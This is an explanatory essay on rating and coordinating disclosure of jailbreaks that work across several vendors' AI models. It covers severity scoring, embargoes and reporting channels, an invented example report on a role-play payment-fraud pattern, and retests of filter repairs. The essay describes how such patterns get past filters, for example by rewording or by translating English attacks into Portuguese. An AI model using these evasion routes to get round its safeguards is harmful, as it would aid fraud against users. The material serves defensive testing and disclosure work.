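The title of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* expresses this worry, calling frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". But the same principle limits how much each additional model should add to a severity rating. If attackers can already break a weak model easily, breaking another of similar ability helps them little. Breaking a much more capable one could help them a great deal, though CJS would already count that as capability gain.

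When a jailbreak works on models from unrelated developers, that can also indicate a shared weakness, which blocking a particular wording may not remove. CJS lets an assessor raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch, so reach could affect the rating indirectly. However, reach only hints that a patch will be slow, because a widespread weakness can be as easy for each vendor to filter as a narrow one. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique reported in June within weeks.

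### The case against

The usual objection to adding reach is that the number of exposed systems belongs under likelihood, not severity. This fits the way CVSS works, but CJS already mixes the two, so its defenders need a better reason to leave reach out. Two of its four axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem. If someone leaks a confidential pattern, its discoverability goes from zero to the maximum although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

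A better argument against adding reach to a severity rating is that it would be double counting. More people can stumble on a pattern that works on many models, and those who find it have more reason to share it. CJS would give the old jailbreak in *Security Stress Test*, which still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full marks for discoverability because it was public, and a high score for ease because it needed no adaptation. A separate term for reach would largely count the same facts again.

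Reach and discoverability overlap only partly. A trusted tester may keep secret a pattern that breaks every major model, and a famous jailbreak may work only on one outdated product. But without a measurement of how strongly the two correlate, any weight for reach would be a guess.

Counting reach can also rank trivial outputs above dangerous ones. Suppose every CJS axis runs from 0 to 4 and someone adds a fifth axis for reach. Pattern X, which gives novices slight help but works on every vendor's models, could then score higher than pattern Y, which gives experts serious help but works on only one model.

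| Axis (all scores invented) | Pattern X | Pattern Y |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 1 |
| Total without reach | 9 | 9 |
| Reach | 4 | 0 |
| Total with reach | 13 | 9 |

The tie at 9 is already questionable, because X makes up for its weak output by being easy to use and public. Capability gain overrides the other axes only when it is zero. Adding reach makes this problem worse by putting X well ahead. The four extra points could also move X up a whole level, which in CJS means several times more serious. That might be right for a harm that adds up over many products, but not for slight help with a cyberattack that most novices still couldn't carry out.

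### A separate field or a tie-breaker

Both sides could accept a report that gives reach its own field next to the severity level. Software security has moved in this direction. According to Resilient Cyber, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) came to supplement CVSS by estimating the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Another method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), sets priorities with a decision tree. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with SSVC.

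The separation seems to have helped. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using EPSS can get the same risk coverage as CVSS-based strategies with one-eighth of the repair work. But EPSS uses more than 1,400 features, including data on real attacks from several security companies. Outsiders would find it hard to build an equivalent for jailbreaks, because people use them inside AI vendors' own services. Reach is at best a crude substitute, since it shows where an attack would work and not whether anyone is using it.

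Combining likelihood and impact into a single label can also hide information readers need. In the OWASP ratings by Moia and colleagues, a threat with a likelihood of 5.8 and an impact of 5.8 is Medium, while one with a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of 3.8 is High. Multiplying the two numbers gives 33 for the Medium threat and 24 for the High one. A reader who sees only the labels is likely to start with the less damaging threat. Showing both numbers lets readers decide which threat matters more to them.

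The drawback of separate fields is that somebody still has to combine them. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken model with access to a company's production systems pose very different risks, even if the same technique works on both. It predicts that most organisations will skip this analysis, as they did with CVSS.

Using reach only as a tie-breaker needs less judgment. The assessor ranks findings by severity level, then orders those within each level by reach, so a widespread trivial jailbreak can never rank above a dangerous one at a higher level. But reach would still have a large influence, because CJS has only five levels and at least eight of any 40 findings must share one.

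Using reach only as a tie-breaker is also too strict for harms that grow with the number of victims. A level 2 pattern that works on ten vendors' models would always rank below a level 3 pattern that works on one. If level 3 is four times as serious and each vendor has a similar number of users, the level 2 pattern could cause more harm in total. For these harms, assessors should estimate how many users are exposed and let that change the ranking. The tie-breaker still suits capabilities that are dangerous in a single attacker's hands.

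In either case, sending plain requests to other models shows how much capability the jailbreak adds, and sending the same requests inside the pattern shows the pattern's reach. A report might read "CJS-3 on Model A; no comparable model answers these requests when asked plainly; the pattern also works on two of six unrelated model families in English and one of six in Portuguese". The report should include the date, because a new model that answers the plain requests could lower the severity, while one on which the pattern works would extend its reach.

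## Reporting, repairing and retesting a pattern that transfers

In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, told AI companies about two jailbreaks that each worked with almost identical wording on most of the major chatbots. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17.

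The public note includes a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek, which said it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own" but thought that their systemic nature raised the risk of an attack, so it treated severity and reach separately.

### Who hears, and in what order

When a pattern works on several vendors' models, one vendor's public fix can expose the others. If Vendor A announces that it has blocked a role-play pattern for payment fraud, readers learn that such a pattern exists and can try versions of it on Vendor B's model. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of security teams, warns of the same problem in software. Unless a flaw is already public or being exploited,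 it recommends a reasonable embargo, a period in which vendors can prepare fixes before anyone publishes.

CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* describes a dilemma that embargoes create. Vendor A's customers shouldn't have to stay vulnerable because Vendor B is slow, but B's customers shouldn't face extra risk because A was fast. CERT/CC sees no single right answer. It reminds vendors that they will meet again in later cases, and that a vendor who repeatedly publishes early will probably be left out of them.

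The dilemma is milder for AI models that run on the vendor's own servers. A software company has to send its patch to customers, which lets attackers study it, but an AI vendor can change a filter without telling anyone. Each vendor can therefore deploy its fix as soon as it is ready and delay only the announcement.

A tester should therefore notify every vendor whose model is confirmed vulnerable, all on the same day, either directly or through a coordinator. Developers of closely related but untested models should come next, since those models probably share the weakness. Telling companies that use the affected models in their own products may let them add a filter early, but every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 3% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 14% with 5 recipients and 46% with 20. CERT/CC warns that with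 enough recipients, a leak becomes so likely that "you might as well go public".

An affected vendor needs working prompts to reproduce the problem, while other developers may need only enough detail to run their own test. Once the fixes are in place, the public can learn the class of attack, the affected models and the dates. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce may tell other developers about a flaw that could transfer to their systems. It may also hold back some attack prompts to check later whether a fix works beyond the published examples.

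Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security flaws and generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. That policy doesn't set a deadline for jailbreaks, but it is a reason not to default to 90 days for them.

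### What the existing channels cover

Researchers may not be free to notify every vendor whose models a jailbreak affects. In their August 2026 proposal in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in their bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those agreements don't clearly allow a participant to tell another vendor about a jailbreak that also works on its models. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no NDA and explicitly allows reports to other vendors. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs.

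Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to act now by narrowing their NDAs, publishing their severity rubrics, accepting reports all year and sharing jailbreak data with each other. An NDA could still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to inform governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade each report and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

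Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a channel for sharing jailbreaks with each other. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 between Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws (including jailbreaks), threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve filters or evaluations. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks.

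This channel would have missed three of the eight services in the 2025 case, because DeepSeek, Mistral and the maker of Grok are not among the six. Brazil's Maritaca AI is not among them either. The Forum also distinguishes sharing information from responding to an incident, so a member that receives a pattern through this channel has not promised to fix it.

Anyone can use a third channel, the reporting tool described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which turns one form into a report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that without the tool, it might take a researcher a day or more to fill in forms for a dozen organisations. At its launch in July 2026, the tool could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations. Reports can go to CERT/CC, which can then arrange disclosure among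 the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

| | Forum agreement | AI Frontiers clearinghouse | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Six member companies | Outside researchers and users | Anyone |
| Who receives the information | The other members | All affected developers and relevant government bodies | Organisations the reporter selects |
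| Coordinates an embargo | No | Yes | Not itself, but CERT/CC can |
| Status | In use since 2025 | Proposal | Working demo |

A clearinghouse would best suit a pattern that transfers, because it would give vendors outside the Forum the same notice as its members. But it would also hold working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports by default.

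### A short report form

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location and how the reporter reached the model, such as through a website or programming interface. Recipients want to know whether the flaw is already public, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for that.

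A report on transfer needs a few more fields. Here is a completed example for an invented finding, without any prompt text.

| Field | Entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Pattern class | Role-play, single message |
| Requests | 60 requests for help with payment fraud, fixed in advance |
| Source model | Model G, version 2.1, programming interface, default filters on |
| Target models | Model H, version 5, and Model K, version 3, same kind of access; no known relation to Model G |
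| Languages | English; Brazilian Portuguese, literal translation checked by two Brazilians |
| Location and dates | São Paulo, October 5–9, 2026 |
| Attempts | One per request, with and without the pattern |
| Judge | Two bilingual people; a third settled disagreements |
| Adaptation needed | None for the results below. A version reworded for Model K, after four changes and two hours, succeeded on 19 of 60 in English |
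| Already public? | No |
| Not tested | Model K in Portuguese; other subjects; other vendors; products with their own system prompts |

The results go in a separate table, as successes over trials:

| Model and language | Plain requests (baseline) | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Model G, English | 2 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Model G, Portuguese | 5 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Model H, English | 1 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
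| Model H, Portuguese | 4 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Model K, English | 0 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The makers of Models G and H should receive the working pattern. Model K's maker should hear about the reworded version, but the report shouldn't say the original transferred to Model K, because two successes against a baseline of zero are too few to show that.

### Testing the repair

Suppose Model G's vendor adds a filter and declares the pattern fixed. The tester first repeats the original test with the same requests, settings and judge. But the vendor has seen those prompts and may have blocked little more than their exact wording, so the tester also needs reworded variants. The tester should ideally write and run these before the repair, because a variant that never worked can't show that the repair succeeded.

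Bunn and colleagues conclude from their experiment with misspelled Portuguese prompts that matching literal text is not enough for a filter. Few of those prompts succeeded, so the experiment modestly supports their conclusion, which is plausible anyway.

The tester then repeats the test in every language where the pattern worked before. Finally, the tester sends harmless requests to check whether the filter blocks too much. Some of these should use the same kind of role-play, because a filter that allows a request for a cake recipe may still block a novelist who asks for a scene about a bank robber.

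| Test on Model G (all figures invented) | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, English, original wording | 45 of 60 succeed | 1 of 60 |
| Pattern, English, reworded | 42 of 60 succeed | 9 of 60 |
| Pattern, Portuguese | 41 of 60 succeed | 37 of 60 |
| Harmless role-play, English | 3 of 200 refused | 14 of 200 |
| Harmless role-play, Portuguese | 4 of 200 refused | 4 of 200 |

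The repair looks almost complete only in the first row. The second row shows that rewording still gets past the filter 15% of the time, and the third shows that the filter barely works in Portuguese. If 6 Portuguese requests stopped succeeding and 2 others started, McNemar's test gives p = 0.29, so the small fall could easily be due to chance. In English, the filter also blocks 11 more harmless requests out of 200. Portuguese speakers avoid this problem only because the filter rarely reacts to their language.

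A vendor that trains a filter only on English examples of a pattern can block it in English but leave it working in Portuguese. Retraining the model itself might carry over better, since models seem to use much the same refusal mechanism in many languages, but only a test in Portuguese can confirm that the fix works there. Until then, the finding's status should read "mostly fixed in English, open in Portuguese". Publicly announcing the English fix would put the vendor's Brazilian users at risk, because anyone who already has the pattern can translate it.

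If none of 60 attempts succeeds after a repair, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

### A guard model for Brazilian Portuguese

Developers can close a language gap by building a filter for the affected language. *CURUPIRA* (Sousa, Cruz-Castañeda et al., 2026) presents such a filter for Brazilian Portuguese, a guard model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

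The Portuguese dataset started with four categories from ShieldGemma, an existing guard model: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Its examples were generated in three stages, by collecting terms and slang, then varying the sentence structures, and then producing the texts. The dataset has 17,513 examples, balanced between safe and unsafe, with 80% used for training and the rest split equally between validation and testing.

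To compare guard models, they used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful texts the filter catches, FP the number of harmless texts it flags, and FN the number of harmful texts it misses. A perfect filter scores 1. A macro F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The figures here are also averages over all test sets and harm categories.

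| Size (billions of parameters) | Curupira | Qwen3Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.74 | – |

The smallest Curupira matches a Qwen3Guard model more than ten times its size, so a company could run it cheaply on every message. But the average is biased toward Curupira, because it includes test examples generated the same way as Curupira's training data, and the largest gains were in the categories this data targeted. Sousa and colleagues also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which may have given that model more false alarms. The gains on several public sets of Brazilian texts, most of them from social media, are better evidence that the training helped.

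None of this shows that Curupira would stop the invented role-play pattern. Its Portuguese tests mainly measure whether it recognizes hateful and otherwise harmful text, not whether it catches jailbreaks, and none of its four categories is specifically about fraud. A vendor considering Curupira should therefore put it through the same repair test as any other filter, including the English rows, because Sousa and colleagues trained it only on Portuguese and report limited losses in their English check.

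A filter for one variety of Portuguese may not suit another. *AMALIAGuard-4B* is a guard model for European Portuguese, and half of its 12 categories concern European data protection law. A Brazilian company would need to test it on Brazilian slang and local forms of fraud before using it.

### Why a transfer rating needs a date

A new model version may block an old jailbreak pattern or remain fully vulnerable to it. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, the model refused every harmful request that testers made without a jailbreak. But *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded every time without modification. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it.

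DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so people can run their own copies. The company can repair its own service and release a safer version, but it can't change copies that others have already downloaded. A pattern may therefore stop working on the official service but still work on a Brazilian company's copy of the same model, so a rating should have a separate date for each.

0DIN's figures for three successive Anthropic models show the opposite trend. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The counts are the vendor's own, and the post also promotes 0DIN's scanning product. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access in June before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue,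 so the counts can't be converted into success rates.

The improvement may be smaller than the catalogue suggests. Researchers find jailbreaks on the models available at the time, so a new model faces many patterns written for older models and few written for it. The count could fall even if the new model were just as easy to break with fresh patterns. FAR.AI's July test provides some independent evidence of improvement, since none of its 1,500 fixed prompts was a universal jailbreak on Fable 5, but those prompts also came mostly from public techniques.

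If 0DIN ran the same catalogue on both Opus models, at least 39 of the 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 failed on Opus 4.8. Ratings copied from the old model to the new one would have been wrong for all of those. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a well-known jailbreak still worked after the update, so assuming that the update had closed it would also have been wrong. Each entry should therefore give the exact version and the date of the last successful test, and a new version should start as "not tested".
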